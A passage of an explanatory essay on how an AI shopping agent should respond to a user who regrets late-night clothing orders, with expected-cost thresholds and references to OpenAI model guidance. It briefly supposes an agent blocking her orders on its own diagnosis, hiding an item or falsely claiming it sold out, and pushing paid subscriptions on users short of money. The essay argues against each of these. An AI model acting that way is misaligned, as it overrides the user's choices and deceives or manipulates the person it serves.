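| Buy at once | 0 | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| Ask first | 2 | 15 | 11.1 | 8.5 |

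At p = 0.3, asking is only slightly better than refusing, but it is the best action for any p between about 0.28 and 0.88. That range matters because ten orders are a small sample, and Ana may complain about bad purchases more often than she mentions good ones.

Her regrets could also mean several things, so the agent should ask about them at a calmer time. If the clothes don't fit, she needs better information about sizes. If the trouble starts when the card bill arrives, a monthly cap would help more than a delay. Or she might enjoy choosing clothes at the end of the day and mind only the effort of sending them back. In that case, blocking her late orders would take away something she values, and the agent could look for shops with easy returns instead.

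Until it knows more, Ana's agent should not treat her ten late orders as a reason to show her new arrivals at eleven at night. Clubic reports that OpenAI's models similarly should not push a paid subscription on free users who say they are short of money and have only simple needs. Ana's agent also should not hide the jacket or pretend it has sold out, since that would give her a false belief and breach Kanwal and Tran's constraint. It can remind her that she regretted seven of her last ten late orders, as long as it also mentions the three she still wears.

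Ana might decide that anything she orders after ten should wait until noon. If the agent handled this as OpenAI handles the sweets, she could cancel the wait at midnight by answering one question. Under the tighter limit thezvi favours, she could cancel it only with considerable effort, or perhaps only the next day. The agent could let her choose between the two in the daytime, with exceptions for gifts and urgent replacements. If she also sets a spending cap, the agent should keep to it even when it rates a bargain as worth the extra money. OpenAI gives its models the same instruction about agreed budgets.

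If Ana were buying gambling credit instead of jackets, and a regretted purchase cost her 360 instead of 30, the threshold would rise from 0.43 to 0.9, and a single question might not be enough. Even then, the agent would have better justification for enforcing a block she had set up herself, or contacting someone she had named, than for acting on its own diagnosis.

Whatever limit she chooses, the agent should ask her again a month later, during the day, whether she wants to keep it. If she drops it after seeing how her orders turned out, the agent has more reason to believe that she wants what she buys.
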